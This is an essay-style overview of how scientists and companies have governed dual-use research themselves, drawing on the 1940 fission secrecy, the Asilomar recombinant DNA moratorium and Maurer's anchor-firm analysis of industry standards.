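# Self-governance by research communities and by companies in dual-use technologies

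## Dual-use technologies and the people who develop them

A dual-use technology is a technology or finding that has legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm, through misuse or accident. Nuclear physics, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) are the standard examples. Since the late 1930s, the people who develop these technologies have tried several times to restrain their own work, with little or no state compulsion. American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940. Molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). AI companies now publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that apply when a model has certain capabilities. People who study these episodes disagree about how much such restraint achieves, and about whether scientists or companies are better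 at it.

### The meaning of dual use

The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies the term "dual-use" to knowledge, methods and products from peaceful research that others may use for harm. Research on pathogens is the clearest biological example. A virologist who alters a virus so that it spreads more easily between mammals may learn which natural strains to watch and may help others prepare a vaccine. But the altered virus could escape from the laboratory, and a published account of the method could help someone start an epidemic. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that can make an experiment "dangerous gain-of-function research", including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. The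 policy acknowledges in a footnote that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, and it asks reviewers to weigh that benefit against the possible harm.

*When All Research Is Dual Use* (Sam Weiss Evans, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2022) describes a case at a US pharmaceutical company where researchers had spent years on AI models that predict whether a candidate drug is toxic. An invitation to a security conference prompted them to make the model search for more toxicity instead of less. In under six hours it produced some 40,000 candidate molecules, most of them probably deadly. They included the nerve agent VX and many previously unknown compounds predicted to be more potent than existing chemical weapons. These were only computer predictions, and a poisoner would still have to make the substance. But the change to the model was small, and the researchers admitted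 that the possibility had never occurred to them, although they had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola.

Evans concludes from this that all research is inherently dual use. Oversight in the life sciences has concentrated on known pathogens and known suspects, so new dangers are most likely to appear where nobody is looking. But a definition this broad gives reviewers no way to decide which projects to stop. The U.S. government has moved partway towards Evans's view. Its 2026 policy replaces lists of agents with a test of outcomes, but an outcome counts as a potential one only if experts in the field would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". WHO notes that different understandings of dual use can lead to different systems of governance. It also finds the traditional concept too narrow because it takes little account of misuse that is reckless or negligent rather than deliberate.

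### From private norms to law

Self-governance means rules that developers make and enforce among themselves, with little or no legal compulsion. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) recommends a broad definition of governance that covers the ways people shape and steer a technology, including self-governance as well as regulation. WHO likewise counts professional norms, publishers' reviews, funders' conditions and liability insurance as governance, alongside treaties and statutes.

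These arrangements lie along a scale that starts with private norms, which nobody outside the group enforces. Many community laboratories for amateur biologists, for example, require members to accept a shared code of ethics. Private rules can still have considerable force. Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* (2017) gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that grew out of American fire insurers' efforts to find out what factory owners were doing to prevent fires. No law required manufacturers to submit their products, but they regularly lost market share if they did not. Governments wrote the laboratory's standards into law only decades later.

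Rules attached to funding fall in the middle of the scale. The oldest such rules in biotechnology are the NIH Guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976 for recombinant DNA work. Institutions that take federal money must follow them, while other companies may do so voluntarily. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a successor that would extend to all biohazards while easing the rules for low-risk research.

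The U.S. government's July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research attaches demanding conditions to federal funding. Before applying, the scientist in charge of a project must attest in writing whether it meets or might meet the policy's definition of such research. If funded work unexpectedly meets the definition, the scientist must halt it at once and report it within 24 hours. A central review body may audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations each year, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that receive no federal money are only strongly encouraged to follow the policy, though neglecting it may count against them if they ever apply. According to a footnote, stopping such research by everyone in the United States would require further legislation.

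It is hard to say exactly where self-governance ends on this scale. Under the July policy, government officials write the rule and set the penalty, but the scientist's own institution appoints a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences to do the first review, so peers do much of the enforcing. A rule is law in the full sense when it binds people whether or not they want anything from the state, as the US regulations on possession of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins do.

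Private norms may also be effective partly because a government can threaten to regulate an industry that fails to regulate itself, a situation that scholars call the shadow of hierarchy. Maurer observes that organisers of private standards have often exaggerated this threat to get their colleagues to comply.

### Scientists, companies and those who are neither

Scientists in a research community work chiefly for credit. *How Academic Science Gave Its Soul to the Publishing Industry*, an essay on Western Washington University's news site, traces American university research to the principles that scientists choose their own subjects and judge the quality of one another's work. The arrangement depends on public money, because companies cannot capture the returns from undirected research and so will not pay for enough of it. The people who can punish a scientist are therefore journal editors,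 funders, employers and peers. Sundaram points out that the head of a laboratory also has power over doctoral students, usually setting their research themes and controlling the money and materials, so a student with doubts about a project may have to risk a career to voice them.

Scientists earn credit by publishing, so they ordinarily have to disclose what they did in enough detail for others to repeat it. This makes their conduct fairly easy to check, but it also means they lose credit when they keep results secret. Maurer recounts that when the physicist Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to keep fission results from Nazi Germany, he proposed a fund to raise the salaries of young scientists who would lose publications as a result.

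A commercial developer depends on revenue and answers to its owners and customers. Investors can withdraw their money, insurers can refuse cover, and people injured by a product can sue. A large customer can impose the most effective discipline, because a supplier that loses the account may not survive. Courts both add to this private power and limit it. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers, whose members made 60 percent of the quality women's wear sold in the country, refused to supply retailers it considered unethical and held trials for offenders. According to Maurer, at least 12,000 retailers complied, more than half of them protesting that they had no choice, until the Supreme Court struck the scheme down under antitrust law. Companies that want to enforce a safety standard on one another have had to work around that ruling.

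Disclosure also works differently in companies. A company must tell investors and regulators what the law specifies, but may keep most of the rest as a trade secret. Information about privately funded experiments tends to stay confidential even when rules cover them. Under the July 2026 policy, universities and companies that receive federal life-science funding must report gain-of-function work funded from other sources, but the U.S. government will treat the reports as proprietary business information where appropriate.

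The two groups overlap. Professors found companies, and companies hire researchers who keep publishing and still care what their former colleagues think. The drug researchers who generated the 40,000 toxic molecules worked for a business and published the result in a scientific journal. The overlap is not new, since some of Szilard's colleagues distrusted his campaign for secrecy because he had taken out a patent. For governance, it often matters which pressures a person faces at a given moment, and a professor with shares in a start-up may face both academic and commercial ones.

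Some developers belong to neither a research community nor a company. Hobbyists practise biology in garages and shared workshops, and independent programmers work at home modifying open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They may have no job, grant or publication to lose. Sundaram interviewed members of community biology laboratories and found more order there than outsiders expect. The laboratories screen applicants, some require people to work in pairs, and several of their leaders helped write a biosafety handbook in 2020. Members have a strong incentive to behave well and to be seen doing so, because one scandal would damage them all. These findings are good evidence about people who join a laboratory with rules, but much weaker evidence about those who work alone.

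### Four ways of responding to a safety norm

To say that a scientist or company "supports" a safety norm can mean four different things. They may endorse it, for example by saying in a survey or open letter that it is a good norm. They may formally adopt it in writing, as when a society votes for a code or a company publishes a policy. They may comply with it in their daily work. Or they may keep to it even when that puts them at a disadvantage, because a rival is about to publish first or a safeguard would delay a product.

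A community can endorse a norm without ever adopting it. Starting in 1999, Maurer helped about six hundred biologists who study mutations plan a shared database, and found that the great majority wanted it. The project began to fail at a meeting where three of the eighty-odd members present said that holding the planned vote would be unethical and split the community. Three hours later, the majority left without voting.

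Researchers can also endorse restraint without complying with it. In April 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot called the proposal to withhold fission results "very reasonable" but too late, and published his own seventeen days later. Szilard's colleagues at Columbia University had complied for a few weeks, holding back a paper on the understanding that Joliot might do the same. They published after he did, when further restraint meant losing credit to a competitor for no evident gain in secrecy.

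For companies, the economist Carl Shapiro worked out when a promise will survive the temptation to break it. In his model, which Maurer summarises, customers pay extra for goods from firms with high standards. Meeting the standard costs money, so a firm that only pretends to meet it earns more until someone catches it. Honesty pays in two situations. Either customers watch so closely that they discover cheating at once, or the premium is so valuable that losing it would cost more than cheating brings in. If the premium is worth *p* a year indefinitely, after the costs of compliance, and the firm discounts future income at a rate *r*, the second condition is

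*p* / *r* > *g*,

where *g* is the one-time profit from cheating. With a premium of $1 million a year and a discount rate of 10 percent, for instance, the firm has $10 million to lose, and a shortcut worth $12 million would tempt it. Hiring an auditor does not remove the problem, because the auditor can profit in the same way by quietly doing less work. Maurer's reply is that the model leaves out enforcers who would themselves suffer from a violation, such as an insurer that has to pay for the fire. They have a reason to go on checking.

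The inequality also explains why good behaviour in quiet years is weak evidence about behaviour under pressure. A firm may comply for a decade while *g* is small, and so may a laboratory, if the premium is taken to be reputation and future grants.

A scientist can sincerely endorse a norm and still breach it unknowingly. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) cites limited awareness as a continuing problem, since many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work could be misused.

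### Why comparison is hard

There are few cases for judging whether scientists or companies govern themselves better. Maurer took part in three attempts to organise a community-wide standard. The mutation biologists deadlocked, and so did a group of academic synthetic biologists, where one dissenter held out against almost two hundred colleagues. The third attempt, a standard for companies to screen orders for custom DNA, spread around the world within months. The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on three projects with different aims, as seen by a man who was helping to run them and who acknowledges the danger of subjectivity. It also concerns only whether the standards were adopted, not whether the companies then followed them.

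Breaches by companies are also harder to detect. A scientist who breaks a rule and publishes the result leaves evidence in print, whereas a company can stop or continue a project without telling outsiders. A short list of known violations by companies may therefore reflect either good conduct or secrecy. Academic records also have gaps, since nobody publishes every experiment, but a researcher who never publishes gives up most of the reward for the work.

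University and company researchers also rarely face the same rule. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan describe a recent example. Under a White House policy of 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, while privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may buy where they like. If university biologists use safer suppliers in 2028, the reason may be the threat to their grants, so the difference will be weak evidence that academics are more conscientious.

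Research communities and companies are also hard to compare because much of the record on research communities comes from biology, while much of the recent record on companies comes from AI. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found no perfect analogue among them. Vermeer judges physical assets far easier to govern than nonphysical ones. An inspector can open the freezer that holds a virus sample, but model parameters can be copied in minutes. An AI company might therefore do worse at governing itself than a university virology laboratory mainly because of what it makes, rather than because it is a company.

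There are three competing interpretations of this record. The first is that research communities govern dual-use work best, because their members understand the dangers, share norms and depend on their colleagues' good opinion. The second is that companies can govern it, provided that customers, insurers and competitors make breaking promises unprofitable. The third is that neither group reliably restrains itself without the state, because private rules cannot bind those who refuse to join and tend to be abandoned when following them becomes burdensome.

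## The case for research communities governing themselves

Supporters of self-governance think research communities govern dangerous work best. They argue that the controls scientists already use to maintain the quality of one another's findings can also restrain research that is scientifically sound but hazardous. Their theory comes largely from Robert Merton's and Michael Polanyi's twentieth-century accounts of science. Their main evidence is the secrecy American physicists imposed on nuclear fission research in 1940 and the halt molecular biologists called to some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974.

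### How scientists police one another

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists feel bound by. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal standards, whatever the nationality, race or rank of the person making it. "Communism" means that findings belong to everyone, so a discoverer can claim recognition but not ownership. Disinterestedness bars scientists from advancing themselves by fraud or bluff, and organised scepticism obliges them to withhold belief until they have examined the evidence.

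Merton thought that fraud was almost absent from science, but he found no satisfactory evidence that scientists were unusually honest. He attributed the rarity of fraud to experts checking one another's results. Scientists answer to people who can judge their work, unlike doctors and lawyers, who deal mostly with clients who cannot. Merton expected standards to slip wherever scientists escaped their colleagues' control and dealt directly with the public. His explanation suits the case for self-governance because it does not assume that professors are more virtuous than company managers.

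Polanyi (1962), a chemist who also wrote philosophy, gave a fuller account of this control in *The Republic of Science*. He compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Each watches what the others have fitted and looks for the next piece, and a director who handed out the pieces would only slow them down. Polanyi argued that each scientist can judge only a small part of science, but that this part includes neighbouring specialities, and the overlaps maintain common standards across fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. Authority in science is therefore mutual, "established between scientists, not above them". This authority is considerable, because scientific opinion determines who gets university posts, which papers journals print and which projects deserve grants.

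Polanyi held that outsiders could not steer research towards the public good, because nobody can foresee where a discovery will lead. In a BBC panel discussion in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of any technical uses for relativity, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded.

Neither essay is about hazardous research, and applying them to it is not straightforward. Merton's norms protect the truth of findings, and he called secrecy the antithesis of the norm of sharing. A scientist who withholds a dangerous result therefore violates the community's own code. Polanyi's anecdote about relativity also complicates the case for self-governance, because if he and Russell could not foresee the bomb in the year it exploded, scientists may miss dangers just as officials do. He also left out industrial and government laboratories.

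Sundaram defines governance broadly and gives a central place to research culture, the habits and sense of responsibility that scientists pick up in training. She also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects. At that stage almost nobody knows anything about it except the people working on it, which is a strong reason to involve them. But she finds that fields differ greatly. Medicine has had written moral codes for centuries, while in pathogen research outsiders, such as epidemiologists and biosecurity specialists, have usually raised the questions of safety and security.

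The argument for self-governance is that a new danger appears first in a laboratory, where specialists can recognise it long before an official could. They warn their colleagues, first privately and then in print. Anyone who ignores the warning risks the good opinion of the people who referee papers, write references and advise on grants. If that is not enough, journals can decline the paper and funders can refuse the money, so even a scientist who doesn't care what colleagues think gains little by going ahead. Any of these steps can fail, and with nuclear fission nearly all of them did before the physicists succeeded.

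### The fission secrecy of 1939 to 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, began to think in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons that split others. The energy could drive a power station or a bomb. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed Szilard's campaign for secrecy from private papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and the mechanisms he then had in mind would indeed not have worked. They also found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

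News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard took his proposal to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both had wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

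On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that American physicists might decide to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published in *Nature* the finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi again to keep the results secret. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

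At the end of March, Szilard's friends proposed a wider plan to the French. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them while manuscripts circulated among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to co-operate, and the organisers brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, joined despite doubting that anyone could keep such a secret.

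Joliot's group refused to join the pact. They disliked secrecy on principle and expected the manuscripts to leak. They also feared that someone would break the pact and take the credit, and with it the money they needed to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan, and the group might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the French result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the Columbia group stopped withholding its own results.

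When war broke out in September, French, British and German physicists stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans carried on. Szilard asked a US government committee to act, but the only response he could get came from an admiral observing its meeting in April 1940, who suggested that the scientists might censor themselves. So Szilard tried to hold back papers one at a time. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. He then asked Fermi to suppress a measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons and so could be used to slow them down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, also asked Fermi to keep the result quiet, and he did.

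This method depended on Szilard hearing about each paper in time, because even leading specialists could fail to see that their own results were dangerous. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made the element neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step towards plutonium, but they had not seen its relevance to fission. Louis Turner of Princeton had gone further and predicted that the next element would be fissionable, but he too had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. He delayed his paper because Szilard asked him to.

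Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a better method that same month. He used his seat on a committee of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to write to journal editors. He proposed that they send all papers on fission to a group of physicists before printing them. The group would release harmless papers and restrict the rest to a small circle of researchers. Breit expected to publish the restricted papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement.

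The censorship lasted. The discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to a book review in *Inference* (2021). *Time* magazine reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences had announced voluntary censorship of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it had cut back from two issues a month to one.

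The journals' agreement left American physicists with little to gain by refusing to withhold their work. One refusal had ended everyone's restraint in 1939, but in 1940 the same editors would stop everyone's papers, and nearly all important American physics passed through Tate's office. Breit's promise about dates also meant that authors lost less by staying silent. However, the editors agreed while France was collapsing, and the European competitors had already gone quiet. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier. The case is good evidence that journals can make secrecy work in an emergency, but it does not show that they could do so in peacetime.

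How much the secrecy achieved is also uncertain. Later in 1940, German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Maurer believes that this choice, made without the American results, largely explains why Germany never built a working reactor. Weart says only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Weart's claim is safer, since nobody can know whether the Germans would have trusted a foreign measurement over their own.

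### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists in the 1970s had a somewhat easier task than the physicists, who had to break the norm of sharing by withholding results they already had. The biologists agreed not to do certain experiments, so they had no results to withhold. They could still lose priority by holding back, and a graduate student was the first to lose it this way.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) uses interviews and letters to trace Janet Mertz's doubts about an experiment she planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, which she joined in December 1970. She intended to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, the instructor, Robert Pollack, objected that bacteria carrying a cancer-causing gene might spread among people. Mertz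 had not seriously considered this, but she had taken an undergraduate class that dealt with the social dangers of genetic engineering, and she already had reservations about where her work might lead. She told Berg that she would not continue. Berg at first saw no real danger, and he suspended this line of work only the following winter, after talking to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

In 1972 Mertz and a colleague discovered a much simpler way of joining DNA. She used it to make the molecules she had planned, but destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria. If she had continued, she might have been the first to clone a gene. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who worked with bacterial genes rather than tumour viruses, used the method to clone one in 1973 and later received the patents. John Morrow, another student of Berg's, had watched Mertz give up her experiment. He chose frog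 DNA because he thought it less likely to raise safety concerns, and with Cohen and Boyer he showed that bacteria could copy animal genes. Berg learned of the experiment only after it was finished and was quite upset.

Yi's history partly fits the theory. Pollack, a fellow scientist, gave the warning years before any government rule, and Mertz's education partly shaped her response, much as Sundaram would expect. But nobody in Berg's laboratory had raised the alarm before Pollack did, Berg was slower to act than his student Mertz, and much of the reward went to researchers who carried on with other materials.

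Berg later led the call for caution. In January 1973 he helped organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where he compared inaction to playing Russian roulette with other people's welfare. Francis Black of Yale replied that even if five or ten people died, their deaths might be justified by the number of lives that cancer research would save.

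The issue reached the wider profession that June, when Boyer announced the cloning result at the Gordon Research Conference on nucleic acids. Some of the younger scientists raised broad social questions about the technique, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the conference's two chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem, and *Science* published the letter.

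The Academy turned to Berg, who convened a small group in April 1974. In a letter that appeared in *Science* on 26 July, they asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria a type of antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have;
- linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy.

The 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" called for a voluntary halt to some recombinant DNA experiments and said that experiments linking animal DNA to plasmids should not be undertaken lightly. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international conference. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer both signed, although the halt affected their own field.

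According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but the moratorium was "universally observed". Sundaram says only that scientists kept to it as far as anyone can know. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence for compliance is that no violation came to light. This is some evidence, since academics who break a rule tend to reveal it by publishing. But the moratorium covered only a few types of experiment, and scientists knew that a conference would reconsider it within months.

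About 150 people, nearly all scientists, attended the conference at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Its organisers excluded biological warfare and the genetic alteration of humans from the discussion, and critics have faulted them for shutting out the public as well. The participants replaced the moratorium with a graded system that matched containment to the estimated risk of each type of experiment. The estimate depended on the source of the DNA and the organism receiving it. Riskier combinations called for stricter laboratory precautions and for safer bacteria and DNA carriers, ideally ones that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants recommended deferring the most dangerous work, including certain experiments with DNA from pathogens.

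The scientists faced legal pressure as well as the pressure of professional conscience. Time's *Doomsday* describes how four lawyers, led by Maxine Singer's husband Daniel, lectured them on their legal responsibilities if an accident occurred. Specialists also disagreed about who should bear the burden of the restrictions. Stanley Falkow, who studied plasmids, complained afterwards that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms, and he thought virologists' interests had heavily influenced the discussions.

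### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, and almost all its members were scientists. Immediately after Asilomar, the committee advised NIH to use the conference's recommendations until more detailed ones were ready. A draft from July 1975 drew many letters, most complaining that it was too lax. That December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item.

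NIH director Donald Fredrickson then insisted on a public hearing, which many of the scientists resented. He issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. The notice announcing them, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, acknowledged that the Asilomar recommendations would have permitted research under less strict conditions. Scientists deserve some of the credit for the added strictness. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, NIH's changes after the hearing mainly added administrative structure, so most of the technical rules were those the committee had voted for.

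Fredrickson calls the beginnings of the affair honourable, but two of his observations weaken the case for leaving such matters to the specialists. By the spring of 1976, little more than a year after Asilomar, the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists", which was partly why he issued the Guidelines without waiting for a legally required environmental review. He also regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become an epidemic pathogen. These experts understood the dangers better than the molecular biologists, who knew the technique best but overestimated its risks.

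Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, writes that Asilomar became a "near-mythic" precedent. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, looked back on it as the start of an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. Berg had been less certain during the controversy. In a March 1977 television interview quoted in the magazine Distillations, he said that the decision had been right for its time and place, but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it again. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, acknowledge that recent laboratory incidents and controversies seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but argue from the history of the first NIH Guidelines that self-regulation is feasible.

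Maurer is less impressed by Asilomar, because asking the government for rules is a limited kind of self-governance. He says that if truckers had asked for similar regulation, journalists would have accused them of trying to capture the regulator. He finds the moratorium more interesting because the scientists themselves suppressed experiments until the government could act.

### Small fields and commercial money

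A common objection to both examples is that they come from small fields with little money at stake. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who favours more restraint in science, concedes in *Our Final Hour* that a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's would be far harder to reach today, because the community is much larger and commercial pressure has intensified competition.

Voluntary agreements are harder to maintain in larger fields because they fail if anyone breaks them. If each laboratory independently has a probability *q* of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all *n* laboratories in a field do so is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. When *q* is 95 percent, that chance is about 60 percent for ten laboratories and about 8 percent for fifty. Real laboratories influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. In early 1939, just two groups, in New York and Paris, were competing to detect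 the neutrons from fission, and even they could not reach an agreement.

Supporters can reply that the number of gatekeepers matters, not the number of scientists. Breit had the cooperation of journal editors, so he did not need a promise from every physicist in America. A field with thousands of researchers may still depend on a few funders and leading journals. This argument works for researchers who need grants and publications, but not for those who can pay for their own work and do not want to publish it.

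Recombinant DNA was largely noncommercial in 1974, but it had begun to attract commercial interest. That May, the *New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day manufacture insulin, and Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, noticed the article. The university applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's behalf in November, four months after both men had signed the call for a halt. Yi quotes a February 1975 memo by Reimers about how it would look for Stanford to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Morrow and another co-author refused to sign away their claims as inventors.

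The moratorium held while commercial interest was growing, but it is weak evidence about how scientists behave once large sums of money depend on their results. Few scientists knew about the patent application before or during Asilomar, and no company's future yet depended on a forbidden experiment. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and breaches of the NIH Guidelines came to light soon afterwards, during the race to clone insulin.

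### What the view predicts

If research communities govern themselves better than companies do, we would expect scientists to follow safety rules more fully in similar work, because their colleagues can see what they do and can damage their careers. We would also expect them to stop sooner when a new danger appears, before anyone is hurt or a government orders them to.

If scientists comply only because they could lose a public grant, their compliance is not evidence for this view. The view also implies that scientists should comply least when their work is secret or when they can succeed without their colleagues' approval.

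## The case for companies governing themselves

American physicists kept fission research secret in 1940 because a few journal editors could stop everyone's papers. Supporters of commercial self-governance argue that markets also have gatekeepers, and that these are harder to defy. A large customer can refuse to buy and an insurer can refuse cover, and a company that loses either may have to close. The argument requires only that executives lose money when they or their suppliers break a rule, not that they be more conscientious than professors.

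Stephen Maurer, the Berkeley lawyer whose *Self-Governance in Science* compares commercial and academic communities, made the practical case in *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2014). He conceded that many people object to private rules because no government made them, but he found it hard to see why anyone should if the rules solve a problem.

### Maurer's comparison of scientists and executives

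Of the three standards that Maurer helped to organise, only the one for companies that make DNA to order succeeded. In the preface to his book, Maurer describes how close the mutation biologists came to agreeing on a shared database. The geneticist Richard Cotton had been trying to win over six hundred colleagues one at a time, which was far too slow. Then, at one meeting, his opponents began to realise that the database might go ahead without them, and in a single afternoon everyone wanted to help. This is an example of tipping, in which staying out becomes less attractive than joining once enough people have joined, and the rest follow quickly. But it did not settle the matter, because three members later talked the biologists out of holding a vote.

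In 2006 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations asked Maurer's group to help synthetic biologists, who experiment with artificial DNA, write a standard against terrorism. By his account, a single dissenter blocked it. A year later Markus Fischer, a German executive, asked him to help DNA manufacturers avoid selling smallpox genes to terrorists, and that effort led to a standard in 2009.

Maurer attributes some of the difference to culture. Executives focus on results, and he thinks they would have cursed the organisers for wasting their time if the meeting had failed. Executives also have more authority. A chief executive who accepts a standard can require staff to follow it and can stop supplying a customer who will not explain an order. Nobody can do this for a scientific field, whose members work for hundreds of institutions and have never agreed to be bound by a majority. Maurer found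 that biologists at Asilomar in 1975 were already preoccupied with the danger of "splitting the community", a fear that gives a determined minority something close to a veto. Companies that disagree can adopt rival standards and see which one customers prefer.

An executive can also order staff to drop a safeguard. Executives' authority lets a company carry out a norm it already wants to follow, but doesn't give the company a reason to follow it.

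Maurer also worked on the projects he describes. He says that he never much cared which side won, that he has footnoted practically all his facts, and that nothing in his argument depends on his own testimony. These precautions reduce the risk of a slanted account, but they can't show that he has identified the right cause from three cases. Other accounts of the 2006 effort make it look less like a contest between a community and one stubborn member. According to an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, 35 groups, including Greenpeace International, published an open letter on the eve of the biologists' meeting, asking the biologists to abandon Maurer's proposal and accept public debate and government regulation instead. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, add that some participants proposed that DNA companies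 screen their orders, but the meeting never formally voted on it. The scientists were under public attack from outside their field, while the companies faced no comparable opposition three years later.

### How a large buyer imposes a standard

In *The New Self-Governance*, Maurer (2017) explains why companies would want a standard by pointing to anchor firms, whose buying power lets them impose standards on their suppliers. Maurer traces this power through six industries: coffee, tuna, fisheries, lumber, food processing and artificial DNA. In each, a few large companies buy from many small suppliers. These suppliers have high fixed costs, such as equipment and training, and earn little on each sale, so they need steady orders to survive. An anchor firm that drops a supplier suffers some inconvenience and perhaps slightly higher prices, but the supplier's cost per unit rises sharply, which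 may force it to raise its prices and lose still more customers. Large companies built these relationships to extract low prices and good quality, but they can use the threat of dropping a supplier to demand almost anything.

The anchor firms do not have to be unanimous. Suppose that buyers spend *D* a year on a product, that a supplier keeps a fraction *m* of its sales after variable costs, and that its fixed costs are *F*. If buyers with a share *s* of the spending insist on a standard, a supplier that ignores it can sell only to the others. It fails if

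*m*(1 − *s*)*D* < *F*.

In a hypothetical market worth $100 million, a supplier with a 20 percent margin and $4 million in fixed costs needs $20 million in sales to break even. Once buyers with more than 80 percent of the spending insist on the standard, no supplier can break even by ignoring it, so the remaining buyers also get products made to the standard, whether they want them or not. If better machines cut the fixed costs to $1 million, the threshold rises to 95 percent. An anchor firm's power therefore depends on production being expensive to set up.

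Canned tuna is Maurer's simplest example. In the 1980s newspapers reported that tuna fishermen were killing dolphins. StarKist, the world's largest processor, worked out a dolphin-safe standard with an environmental group and announced that it would buy only tuna that met it. Its two main competitors followed almost immediately, and together the three had 84 percent of US canned tuna sales. Suppliers found it cheaper to fish one way for every buyer than to keep separate facilities. By 2007 fishing was killing about three thousand dolphins a year, down from eighty thousand. The US government had also applied diplomatic pressure and passed a law, but Maurer thinks these mattered little, since the industry does not seem to have changed its practice after the World Trade Organization ruled against the official standard in 2012.

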